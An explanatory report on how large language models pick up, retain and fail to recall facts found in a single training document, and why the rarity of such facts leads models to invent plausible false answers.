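# How language models handle facts that come from a single training source

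## What it means for a fact to have one source

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting what comes next in a very large collection of documents, and it picks up facts in the process. Many of the facts people ask about, such as the capital of France, appear in that collection many times. A sole-source fact appears in only one document, such as a local newsletter, a preprint or a personal web page, not counting copies. A model asked for such a fact may or may not be able to produce it, and it usually can't reliably say where the fact came from or how far to trust it.

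### How facts get into a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect a large amount of text and clean it, which includes removing duplicates. Then, in pretraining, they run the text through a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. When the network predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but needs further training to become an assistant.

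A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical account of a family of open models, treats every token in a document as "a label for the context before it". A page containing 2+2=5 therefore has one wrong label among many right ones. The date of a local event provides a few labels in a training run of about 15 trillion tokens, the figure for the largest K2-Horizon model.

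Whatever a model can state from its weights, without looking anything up, is its parametric knowledge. This knowledge is as uneven as the text behind it. Training reinforces information that appears often, while rare information, as *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) puts it, may be only partly learned or missing. Nor do the weights work like an archive. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, has a card explaining that ChatGPT is not a database and that the model itself has no means of going back to find an answer in its training texts. (Models can reproduce some passages word for word, but that is a different thing from consulting them.)

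A model can also get a fact through retrieval, in which software around the model searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the model's input. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, measured how much this helps, using small models called nanochat whose training collection of 97 million web documents is public. They tested the models on questions that people had typed into Google and whose answers occur in the collection. One version with 1.9 billion parameters answered about 20% of them correctly from its weights alone, and 47% when the researchers also gave it the relevant passage from the training collection.

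### One document, one origin, one exposure

Suppose that one issue of a local history society's newsletter gives 14 May 1911 as the day the Harrow Lane footbridge opened, and that no other document in a model's training data gives the date. The society and the bridge are invented for this example.

A document is a single text in the training data, such as a web page containing a newsletter article that reports the day a bridge opened. An origin is the place where somebody first made a claim. If fifty websites repost the article, there are fifty-one documents but one origin, and the reposts add no evidence that the bridge opened on that day. An exposure is one occasion in training when the model processes a text stating the fact. A document can supply several exposures if the developers train on it more than once, or none if they leave it out of the final mix.

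The number of exposures affects whether the model's weights store the date, while the number of origins affects whether anyone should believe it. Researchers often count documents instead because they are the easiest of the three to count, but the number of documents can be very different from the number of exposures or origins.

The web is full of copies. *Olmo 3* (2025), which gives an unusually detailed account of an open model's data, reports that 38.7 billion web pages remained after the first filters. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, left 9.8 billion, and a final pass to remove repeated passages left 9.7 billion. This process, called deduplication, also discards the number of copies each page had. The developers accept this as a drawback, since they regard that number as a weak sign of quality.

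The developers then deliberately reintroduced some repetition. They used a classifier to score the pages for quality, repeated the best ones up to seven times and dropped the worst. The pool held 9.67 billion web documents and the final mix 3.15 billion, so at most a third of the deduplicated pages appeared in training even once. Judging by the token counts, the model went through the scientific preprints in the pool about 2.4 times on average, compared with roughly 0.7 times for Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. A fact found only in a preprint might therefore appear two or three times in such a model's training, while one found only on a history society's website could easily not appear at all.

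Developers may also train a model on whole collections more than once. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) notes that the stock of public human writing is growing more slowly than demand for training text, so developers increasingly repeat data. It cites an earlier finding that up to about four passes over the same data are nearly as valuable as fresh text.

Other developers keep and use the copy count. For *FineWeb2*, a collection covering more than a thousand languages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) kept one page from each cluster of near-copies, recorded the cluster's size, and used that to decide whether to include the page once or as many as ten times. In French, pages with no copies failed the quality filters more often than average, and those that passed were included only once. A French newsletter that nobody had reposted would fall into this group.

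Deduplication can also change which source the model is trained on. For *K2-V2* (2025), the predecessor of K2-Horizon, the developers preferred curated collections to raw web pages when choosing which near-copy to keep, and newer documents to older ones. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently collected copy. Neither rule favours the original, so if a regional news site reposted the footbridge article last year, the repost may well be the copy that survives, with the news site's name on it instead of the society's.

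The sorting makes mistakes in both directions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline built for speed whose developers accept some false positives, so it will sometimes delete a distinct document as a copy of another. The opposite error, missing a copy, occurs in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish print from before 1918. Digital libraries sometimes held the same newspaper issue under several identifiers, and Google had uploaded some scans three times. The compilers removed 418 such documents out of 298,102, but when they tested a sample of 2,944 documents afterward, about 6% were at least half contained in another document in the collection. A method that compares whole texts misses long quotations and partial reprints. According to the *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), some developers leave near-copies in on purpose so that widely copied documents keep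 some extra weight.

Deduplication can also miss translations. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each language separately, so an article and its translation would both stay. A retelling in different words would stay too, because the usual methods look for shared runs of words. If a newspaper columnist rewrites the footbridge article, a second document states the date, so it is strictly no longer a sole-source fact, but it still has only one origin. Machine-written training text can repeat facts in the same way. K2-Horizon's developers prepared about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and they based some of that text on pages retrieved from an index of 994 million web documents. A claim on one of those pages could pass into a new text with no trace of its origin.

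*FictionalQA* (2025), a set of made-up events for studying how models learn facts, calls it "very difficult to quantify how often a fact actually occurs during training". Gu and colleagues came about as close to counting as anyone can with a real collection. For each question, they retrieved the hundred most promising documents, searched them for the answer as a string of characters, and had a second language model check whether the surrounding text answered the question. A matching string appeared somewhere for 73.9% of the Google questions, but only 66.2% had a passage that answered them. The larger models, working from their weights alone, were more than twice as accurate when the answer was found in more than fifty documents as when it was found in one to five. This is good evidence that frequency matters, but the lowest group mixes facts found in one document with facts found in five,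 and the method would not detect whether all five had copied the same source.

### Facts that a model has to have met

Some facts can be worked out from others. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call these systematic and give the example that 572 is less than 120,523. A model that has learned how numbers are ordered can get this right without having seen that pair. They contrast systematic facts with arbitrary ones, such as who ate what for lunch, where and on which day. No rule determines these, so a model that has not seen such a fact in its training data generally cannot tell the true version from the many plausible false ones.

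The footbridge example includes both sorts of fact. A model could infer from the calendar that 14 May 1911 was a Sunday, but the date itself is arbitrary. Some facts fall in between, because other facts may support an educated guess, as *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes in a study of models trained on Wikipedia. If other documents put the opening of the railway under the bridge in 1909, and a photograph from 1912 shows the bridge standing, a model could narrow the bridge's opening down to a few years. Even if it then guessed the right year, it would have only about one chance in 365 of guessing the right day. A model that gives the right day has therefore almost certainly been trained on the newsletter or a text derived from it.

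Gu and colleagues found that a 1.9-billion-parameter model correctly answered about 20% of the questions whose answers they could find in the training collection, but only 0.8% of the rest. Some of the rest may have been harder questions, but the gap is very large.

Kalai and Vempala tie the rate at which models invent answers to the share of facts that occur only once in the training data. In a collection the size of the web, they think, whether a fact occurs only once depends on what kind of fact it is. Even a scientific article that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, on an institution's pages and in several indexes. But notes of public meetings are full of unremarkable details that no one has reason to repeat, and a history society's newsletter is much more like those notes than like a scientific article.

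### Four replies to one question

Suppose now that someone asks a model, with no search tool attached, when the Harrow Lane footbridge opened. It might give any of these replies:

- "The Harrow Lane footbridge opened on 14 May 1911."
- "According to the local history society's newsletter, it opened on 14 May 1911."
- "The Harrow Lane footbridge opened on 3 September 1908."
- "I don't know when it opened."

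The reply that credits the newsletter is the most useful, since it gives the date and shows the reader how thin the evidence is and where to check it. A reader who does not already know the answer cannot tell the bare correct date from the invented one, because both replies have the same form and sound equally confident. Admitting ignorance is right if the model never learned the date, but if it did, the admission withholds something the reader probably could not have found anywhere else.

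To choose well among these, a model would need to distinguish a trace of the newsletter from a plausible guess and identify the newsletter as the only source. Training helps very little with this. The newsletter page trains the model to predict the date from the words before it, but nothing on the page indicates that no other document confirms or contradicts that date. In *The SMeL Test*, a benchmark of how well models weigh good sources against bad ones, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) point out that developers pretrain models on undifferentiated text "without metadata", so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by style. It also seldom processes two documents on the same subject side by side, so it has little chance to compare them. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe the resulting parametric knowledge as "not cleanly attributed".

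Data cleaning can remove even the clues inside a document. Olmo 3's developers ran their last cleaning pass separately on 57 portions of the collection. It cuts repeats of any passage of 500 bytes or more (about 80 words) and guarantees only that at least one occurrence survives somewhere. If a newsletter printed the same long notice about the society in every issue, the pass could remove that notice from the issue that mentions the footbridge. The model would then train on the date without the society's name nearby.

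Identifying a fact's source is easier when the sources are in the model's input, but models still make mistakes. *LaunderBench* (2026) describes a test in which twelve models had to label each link in a chain of people passing on a report. Some traced the chain perfectly, while others mistook relayed reports for first-hand testimony even though the input included the whole chain. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) examines a related difficulty: a document and the model's weights may both support the same answer. In its example, a model asked for France's capital answers "Paris" whether or not the document supplied with the question is relevant. The model reports the document as its source if it is relevant, and its own knowledge otherwise. When a model answers from its weights with a fact that had only one training source, there is no document or chain in the input to check.

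Developers could label training text with its source. Ahdritz and Kleiman mention several experiments that added web addresses or document identifiers to the text. They expect that more capable models trained this way could become better judges of sources, though the experiments they knew of in 2025 were small proofs of concept. A web address would at least give the model a chance to link 14 May 1911 to the society's website, but it would not show that no other site had the date.

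## How a fact seen once is stored, and why it may not come out when asked

A model can give the footbridge's opening date from memory only if its weights retain some trace of the newsletter. Seeing the newsletter once changes the weights slightly, and later training undoes much of that change. Even if the weights still hold the date, the model may not produce it when a question is worded differently from the newsletter.

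### One exposure, step by step

Suppose the model is trained on the newsletter page, which contains the sentence "The Harrow Lane footbridge opened on 14 May 1911." At each point in the page, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on the token that comes next, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token. The loss on "14" is about 3.4 nats if the model gave it a probability of 1 in 30, but only 0.01 nats if the probability was 99 in 100.

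The training procedure then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this for many documents at once. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which each update covered about 2.1 million tokens, and the footbridge's date would be perhaps four of them.

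Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, work out what one exposure achieves under Adam, a common training procedure that takes smaller steps on weights whose gradients are usually large. To a first approximation, one exposure lowers the loss on a fact by

η × Σ gᵢ² / √vᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the overall size of the steps, gᵢ is the fact's own gradient on weight i, and vᵢ is a running average of the squared gradients on that weight from all the training text. The sum runs over all the weights. If other text produces large gradients on a weight, vᵢ is large and the fact barely changes that weight. In this model, the network can produce the fact once the gains from its exposures add up to some threshold. The formula covers only the gain from an exposure, since Lu and Zhang leave out forgetting.

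Banaei and colleagues measured the gain in OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters and a published training recipe. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, and randomly picked one from each pair. Then they reran a late, 50-billion-token stage of the model's training with the chosen documents inserted. They compared the result with the original model, which had trained on the same data without those documents.

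In 4,832 of the pairs, the model had not seen the chosen document before and trained on it once. This raised the document's log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token more than its partner's, or about 2% on the probability of each token. If a four-token date gained only this average amount, its probability would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 915. A date probably gains more than an ordinary word because unexpected tokens produce larger gradients, but one exposure would usually leave it far from being the model's most likely answer.

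The experiment also showed how much a model learns from similar documents. Most of the inserted text came from scientific preprints. Training raised the log-probability of preprints held out of training by 0.0421 nats per token, and training on a particular preprint raised its log-probability by only 0.0232 more. A model trained on many local newsletters may likewise learn more about how newsletters announce a bridge opening than about when any one bridge opened.

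### What later training erases

Banaei and colleagues tested the model after every 1,000 updates. A document's log-probability jumped soon after its exposure, then fell as later text overwrote the change. Of the highest measured gain, 68% remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The real losses are larger, because the first test came on average about 500 updates after the exposure, when part of the gain had probably already faded.

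The learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage, so documents inserted early produced a larger initial gain than late ones (0.0843 nats against 0.0217). The early gains also had longer to fade, and 21% of them remained at the end, compared with 82% for late documents. Both groups therefore finished with a gain of about 0.018 nats. With a different learning-rate schedule, either early or late documents might finish with the larger gain. The further training that turns a base model into an assistant erased much less, leaving 89% of the average gain.

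An earlier study, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), found the same rise and fall. Models learned a fact through a series of small increases in its probability, with some forgetting in between. The forgetting followed a power law, fast at first and then more and more slowly. Models trained on duplicated text forgot faster, so fifty identical reposts of the footbridge article may help a model retain the fact less than one would expect from their number.

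*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) uses a simplified simulation of 10,000 separate memories, a few of which come up very often and most of which rarely do. Each occurrence moves a memory toward full strength, and every 32 updates all the memories lose 1.5% of their strength. The common ones settle near full strength, while the rare ones come up too seldom to recover what they lose. Forgetting in a real network is less uniform, but the simulation shows why a fact seen only once is so easily lost, since no later exposure rebuilds it.

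### Why larger models keep more rare facts

A larger model has more room, so common and rare material compete less for the same weights. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 simple prediction tasks, some much rarer than others. Each task requires several features, which are patterns the network can represent internally. Huang and colleagues show mathematically that a network with room for N features ends up with the N most useful ones, where a feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much of the task it accounts for.

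A narrow network therefore fills up with features for the common tasks. It can learn a rare task for a while, but training on the common tasks soon overwrites it. A wide network eventually learns the common tasks well enough that their gradients shrink and stop overwriting what it has learned from the rare task.

The researchers observed this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presenting it in a concentrated batch, which kept its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept part of it and built on it with each new batch.

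Huang and colleagues inserted invented tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complicated tasks, and gradients from different tasks interfered with one another less in those models. A model sees many examples of a task but may see a sole-source fact only once, which leaves even a larger model with no further examples to build on. With less interference, though, the trace of that one exposure should fade more slowly in a larger model.

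### How many exposures it takes

Lu and Zhang trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each of whom appeared between 1 and 256 times. Every biography gave six facts, such as a birth date and an employer. When a model of about 40 million parameters trained only on the biographies, the number of exposures at which learning rose most steeply had fallen to around 2 to 4 by the end of training. When the researchers mixed the biographies into web text, for a total of a billion tokens, the model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. The share of facts it could produce rose from 20% to 80% somewhere between about 10 and 100 exposures.

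The test was easy. The prompt was a sentence from the training biographies, cut off just before the answer, so the test didn't show whether the model could answer a question worded differently. The biographies were also much more uniform than real web pages.

A developer who watches only the average loss could easily miss changes in the number of exposures a fact requires. Training with 4-bit numbers, which saves computation, raised that number by 52% on web text, while the loss on held-out text rose by about 2%. Average loss gives rare facts very little weight. In the runs on biographies alone, half of the tokens that stated facts were about the people who appeared 256 times.

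Exposure counts from other experiments are even higher. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters learned invented facts and then answered multiple-choice questions about them. Accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Differences in the test, the facts and the surrounding text could all account for the gap between these numbers and Lu and Zhang's.

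Banaei and colleagues found that a document's average log-probability grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, with no threshold. At 32 exposures, the average gain was 0.73 nats per token, enough to double a token's probability. This is consistent with a threshold for producing the fact, since "14 May 1911" can become steadily more probable for a long time before it overtakes the other dates the model might give.

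Nobody controls how often a model sees a real fact in training, so researchers have to estimate it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues estimated it from how often the relevant names appeared in the training data, and found much slower learning than the controlled experiments do. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests that this is because counting names probably overcounts exposures, since a document can mention the footbridge without giving its date.

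The counts in NanoKnow avoid much of this problem, because Gu and colleagues checked that each document answers the question. Accuracy more than doubled from the rarest answers to the most common, but only in their larger models. Their smallest models, with 561 million parameters, gave the exact answer to about 0.4% of the Google questions answered in the collection, while models with 2.2 billion parameters got about 25% right. Frequency seems to help only once a model is large enough to retain much. When the researchers put the passage containing the answer into the input, frequency mattered less, though the models still did better on answers that appeared often in training.

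Models do sometimes learn rare facts. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge through training, tested a one-billion-parameter model after every 20,000 training steps. The model learned about 8% of the facts that occurred one to ten times in its data, and forgot about 5% of those that occurred more than a thousand times.

These counts shouldn't be applied directly to a frontier model. Lu and Zhang's models have fewer than 100 million parameters, and the largest in NanoKnow has 2.2 billion. Lu and Zhang leave open what happens at production scale. Interference should erase less of what a frontier model learns from each exposure, but the model also trains on far more text afterward. Developers seldom publish the training data, so outsiders usually can't count exposures. The general pattern, in which each exposure adds a little and later training removes part of it, is more reliable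 than any particular number.

### Stored but out of reach

A model has encoded a fact if it can complete the fact in a context like the one it was trained on. It recalls the fact if it can also produce it in answer to a question worded differently. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in *Physics of Language Models* that a model can encode facts almost perfectly and still recall almost none of them.

Allen-Zhu and Li wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, one each, with six facts always in the same order, and trained a model on them 540 times. Given the start of a biography, the model predicted the beginning of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. It answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and did much better on birth dates, which came straight after the name, than on the other facts.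 A larger model trained on the biographies 1,350 times did no better.

Each of these people had one biography, which the model saw hundreds of times, so a shortage of exposures can't explain the failure. The problem was a lack of variety. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in both wording and sentence order. In this setting, reordering the facts helped more than rewording them. Accuracy reached 70% with five reshuffled versions of the same sentences, but only 41% with five differently worded versions in the same order.

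To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until the word before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to 100%. The model had tied the employer to the preceding facts, such as the university, instead of to the person. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could read nearly every fact as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

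Suppose the society's newsletter gives the footbridge's opening date at the end of a paragraph about the parish council and a wet spring. A model trained on that one paragraph might produce the date when given the rest of the paragraph, but not when asked "When did the Harrow Lane footbridge open?"

Facts seen once are easier to retrieve after training on real data than in this experiment, for reasons that Allen-Zhu and Li tested. When they gave varied biographies to only some of the people, accuracy improved for the others too, so a model can learn to attach facts to names from well-documented subjects and do the same for obscure ones. Mixing questions and answers about half of the people into the original training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, although each of them still had only one biography.

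Larger models also benefit from varied wording. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that learned new facts either from one repeated statement or from varied examples. After repetition, the models' answers were often roughly but not exactly right, so accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. Varied examples made them better at applying a fact or combining it with others.

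A model's training before it encounters a fact also matters. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a 410-million-parameter model on the capitals of invented countries. One copy received the facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), while the other received the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

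Both copies completed the new statements more than 99% of the time. But when Jang and colleagues asked for a capital as a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had been trained on, the first copy got none right and the second got 97.7%. Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts left its score at zero. The earlier practice helped even when its facts were wrong. When the researchers taught a copy the wrong capitals in an entry-like form, it later answered 64% of the list requests correctly.

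The failure came from the last few words before the answer. In a version of the experiment that covered several kinds of facts, ending the list request with "is" instead of a colon raised the first copy's accuracy from almost nothing to 81%. Jang and colleagues also repaired the list request by replacing the network's internal state just before the answer with the state that the statement produced. The fact was stored in the weights, but the list request put the network in the wrong state to produce it.

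An assistant has been trained on many questions, so it should handle an ordinary question about the footbridge better than the first copy did. It could still fail on more unusual requests. In the same experiment, the copy that had practised five forms scored only 16.5% when the request read "X's capital is", because that wording was too unlike anything it had practised.

### What frontier models encode but cannot recall

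Researchers can test for the same gap in commercial models without access to their weights or training data. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on it, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. Each fact comes from a passage that links two things, such as a band and the club where it first played. A direct question asks for the one mentioned second in the passage, and a reverse question asks for the one mentioned first.

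To test encoding, the researchers gave the model the original passage, typically about 100 words, up to the point where the answer appears. The model then either continued the text or answered a question placed at the end. They counted a fact as encoded if, out of eight attempts, more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to meet the same threshold without the passage on all four of the benchmark's ordinary questions, two direct and two reverse.

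They gave the ordinary questions both with and without thinking, in which a model writes out intermediate text before its answer. They always tested encoding without it, because a model that can think may work out an answer that it has never stored. The results sort each fact into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Completes the original passage | Answers all four questions at once | Answers them after thinking |
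|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

The strongest models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly 25 to 33% of them without thinking and 11 to 12% with thinking. In the Gemma 3 family of smaller open models, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, recall failures made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

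The gap between obscure and popular facts was wider in recall than in encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages with the fifth from the most-visited. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

Reversed questions were harder too. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. When the questions were multiple choice, the reversed ones were no harder than the direct ones for nearly all the models. A model asked "What opened on 14 May 1911?" might therefore fail to name the footbridge but still pick it from a list.

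Changing the phrasing made no significant difference, which seems at odds with the results of Jang and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that commercial models have already been trained on many kinds of questions, while Jang and colleagues' first copy had been trained only on statements.

These results don't show that a frontier model encodes 95% of everything it was trained on. Developers favour Wikipedia as training data, and other sites copy, translate and summarise it, so a model may have seen the facts on even a rarely visited page many times. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to other collections. Models probably fail to encode a fact much more often when it appears only in a local newsletter, since a single exposure had so little effect in the OLMo 2 experiment.

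### What thinking can and cannot recover

Thinking before answering can help a model recall facts it has stored, which is surprising because recalling a date, for example, involves no reasoning in the usual sense. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that thinking-optimised models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking helped most with obscure facts. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of the obscure facts it had encoded from 63% to 83%.

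Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, propose two explanations. Writing extra tokens gives the network more computation before it answers, which helps regardless of the tokens' content. Writing down related facts can also lead it toward the fact being asked for. Asked about the footbridge, a model might first write that the railway below opened in 1909 and that the local history society has written about the crossing, which brings it closer to the wording that gave the date in its training data. But Gekhman and colleagues also found that when a model invents facts along the way, its final answer is more likely to be invented too.

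Models don't necessarily make the best use of thinking by default when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling one open model to think step by step raised its recall by only 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of general-knowledge questions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made models better at retrieving facts from their weights.

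Results were worse in a much larger test. For *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, in Arabic and English, about 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. They labelled a fact unknown if fewer than a quarter of a model's eight attempts were correct. Depending on the model and the language, 67 to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among facts from the most popular tenth of pages, each model's share of unknowns was at least 58%.

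Thinking made little difference. It raised the share of facts that Gemma-4-12B answered reliably from 6.5 to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0 to 11.7% in English. On a subset of 150,000 facts, switching a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, from its low to its high thinking setting made it write about twenty times as much and raised the share it answered reliably in Arabic from 11.5 to 16.1%. Both models' thinking was about twice as long for facts they didn't know as for facts they did, and nearly all of the extra text led to a wrong answer.

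Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The open models that Aijaz and colleagues tested have between 8 and 120 billion parameters, and Calderon and colleagues also found many encoding failures in smaller open models. The facts differ too, since Arabic pages about local culture probably have fewer copies on the web than the pages Calderon and colleagues used. Aijaz and colleagues' automatic marking also rejected some correct answers, so the share of unknown facts is somewhat overstated.

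The tests also measure different things. Aijaz and colleagues argue that their models lacked the facts, because 91 to 98% of the unknown facts never appeared in any of eight attempts. But they only asked questions, and never gave a model the original passage to complete. Allen-Zhu and Li's model would also have seemed to lack the facts on such a test, even though it could recite the biographies. Aijaz and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the two cases, and say that it makes no practical difference. That is true for a user with no search tool who wants the date of the footbridge, but the difference matters a good deal to a developer. A model that has encoded the date may need only a better prompt or better training in recall, while one that hasn't needs the newsletter itself.

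### Rewriting a document so that it can be recalled

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers rewrite rare but important documents in several ways before pretraining, because waiting until fine-tuning is often too late. A small model with no knowledge of the subject can do the rewriting. For the footbridge, it might put the date first in one version, put the bridge's name first in another, and write a third as a question and answer. Even reshuffling the sentences would help.

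They say little about the resources this would require. Five versions of every document would mean about five times as many training tokens, so a run of 15 trillion tokens, like that of the largest K2-Horizon model, would grow to 75 trillion, with a similar increase in computing. Producing the rewrites would add to this. A developer could rewrite only selected documents, but somebody would have to decide that a history society's newsletter was worth rewriting, and the usual quality filters may already have removed it.

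Practice in answering questions takes less training, since it carries over to facts that the practice never covered. When Jang and colleagues used 5% of the full exposure to other request forms, accuracy on list requests reached 38%, compared with 0.3% for the same amount of paraphrased statements. This kind of training can help a model recall a date only if the date has left a usable trace.

Rewriting has drawbacks besides the cost of computing. If the small model doing the rewriting copies 1911 as 1917, it will put a conflicting date into the training data. If the rewrites leave out the society's name, five documents will state the date with nothing to connect them to their single source. A model trained on them would then be more likely to give the right date but less able to tell the user that it comes from a single newsletter.

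## Why models invent answers where facts are rare

A model with no usable trace of the newsletter will often give a specific false date for the opening of the Harrow Lane footbridge, such as 3 September 1908, when it could answer "I don't know". Many researchers call this hallucination, but confabulation is a more exact word for a fluent, specific and false statement that fills a gap in knowledge. Part of the explanation is statistical and applies to any model that predicts text well, whatever its design. It starts with a method for estimating how much the training data left out.

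### Estimating what the data left out

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 statements that give the opening date of a bridge, drawn independently and at random from everything people write on the subject. Famous bridges appear many times, but 200 of the statements give a date that occurs only once in the collection. These 200 are singletons, so the singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 based on an idea of Alan Turing's, uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next statement will be new to the collection. If the researcher removes one statement at random, it will be missing from the other 999 only if it was a singleton, which happens 20% of the time. The next statement the researcher draws is also a random one compared with about a thousand others, so its chance of being new is about 20% too.

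The algebra is short. If statement i has probability pᵢ on each draw, the expected singleton rate after n draws is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is also exactly the chance that the last of the n draws differs from all the earlier ones. With 1,000 draws, the estimate is usually accurate to within two or three percentage points.

About 20% of the probability therefore belongs to facts missing from the collection. Statisticians call this the missing mass. It is a share of what people write, not of all bridges. People seldom write about the missing bridges, so they may far outnumber the bridges in the collection.

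### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala use the singleton rate to set a lower limit on how often a calibrated model makes false statements. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to whole statements by grouping those that a model is equally likely to generate. They call the model calibrated if the probability it gives each group matches that group's share of real text.

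Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration. In the bridge example, about a fifth of future statements will be absent from the training data. A model that gave such statements no probability would have a very high loss whenever one came up, so a good predictor gives them about 20% of its probability in total. The training data doesn't show which unseen dates are true, so the model has to spread that 20% over a great many plausible ones.

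This is harmless when the model is predicting someone else's text, as a phone keyboard does when it suggests the next word. But when the model writes its own text, it chooses according to the same probabilities. About a fifth of the time it states a date it has never seen, and nearly all such dates are false.

In symbols, the theorem is

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

- g(H) is the share of the model's statements that are false.
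- MF is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate.
- Mis is the model's miscalibration, from 0 for a perfectly calibrated model up to 1.
- s describes how far false statements outnumber true ones: there are at least eˢ plausible false statements for every true one.
- n is the number of training documents.
- δ is the chance that the limit fails to hold.

If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, it makes false statements at least 20% of the time, less the two small terms at the end. A miscalibration of 0.05 lowers this minimum to 15%.

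The small terms can be large enough to cancel the limit. For 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the last term is 0.196 with only 1,000 documents, which is enough to do so. With a million documents and the same singleton rate, it is 0.006. The other term depends on the kind of fact. If a bridge could have opened on any day in the past 200 years, there are about 73,000 false dates for each true one, and the term is 0.004. With a million documents, the model's false-statement rate is then at least 14%. Birthdays have only 364 false dates for each true one, so the term is 0.82 and the theorem gives no lower limit on the false-statement rate.

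The proof assumes that the model generates text without a prompt, that the training documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, and that each contains at most one fact and no errors. Kalai and Vempala chose these conditions, which are more favorable than real ones, to show that models generate false statements even then. They also assume that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is the most questionable assumption, because real facts often follow patterns.

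The limit can't be raised much in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple model that memorises every fact in its training data. In the bridge example, it would recite a memorised fact 80% of the time and otherwise pick an unseen statement at random. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its false-statement rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

The theorem also applies to each kind of fact separately. If half of all posts about what somebody had for lunch appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. Most published articles are mentioned there repeatedly, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references.

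### Writing a true statement and recognising one

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result in a different way. It opens with a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

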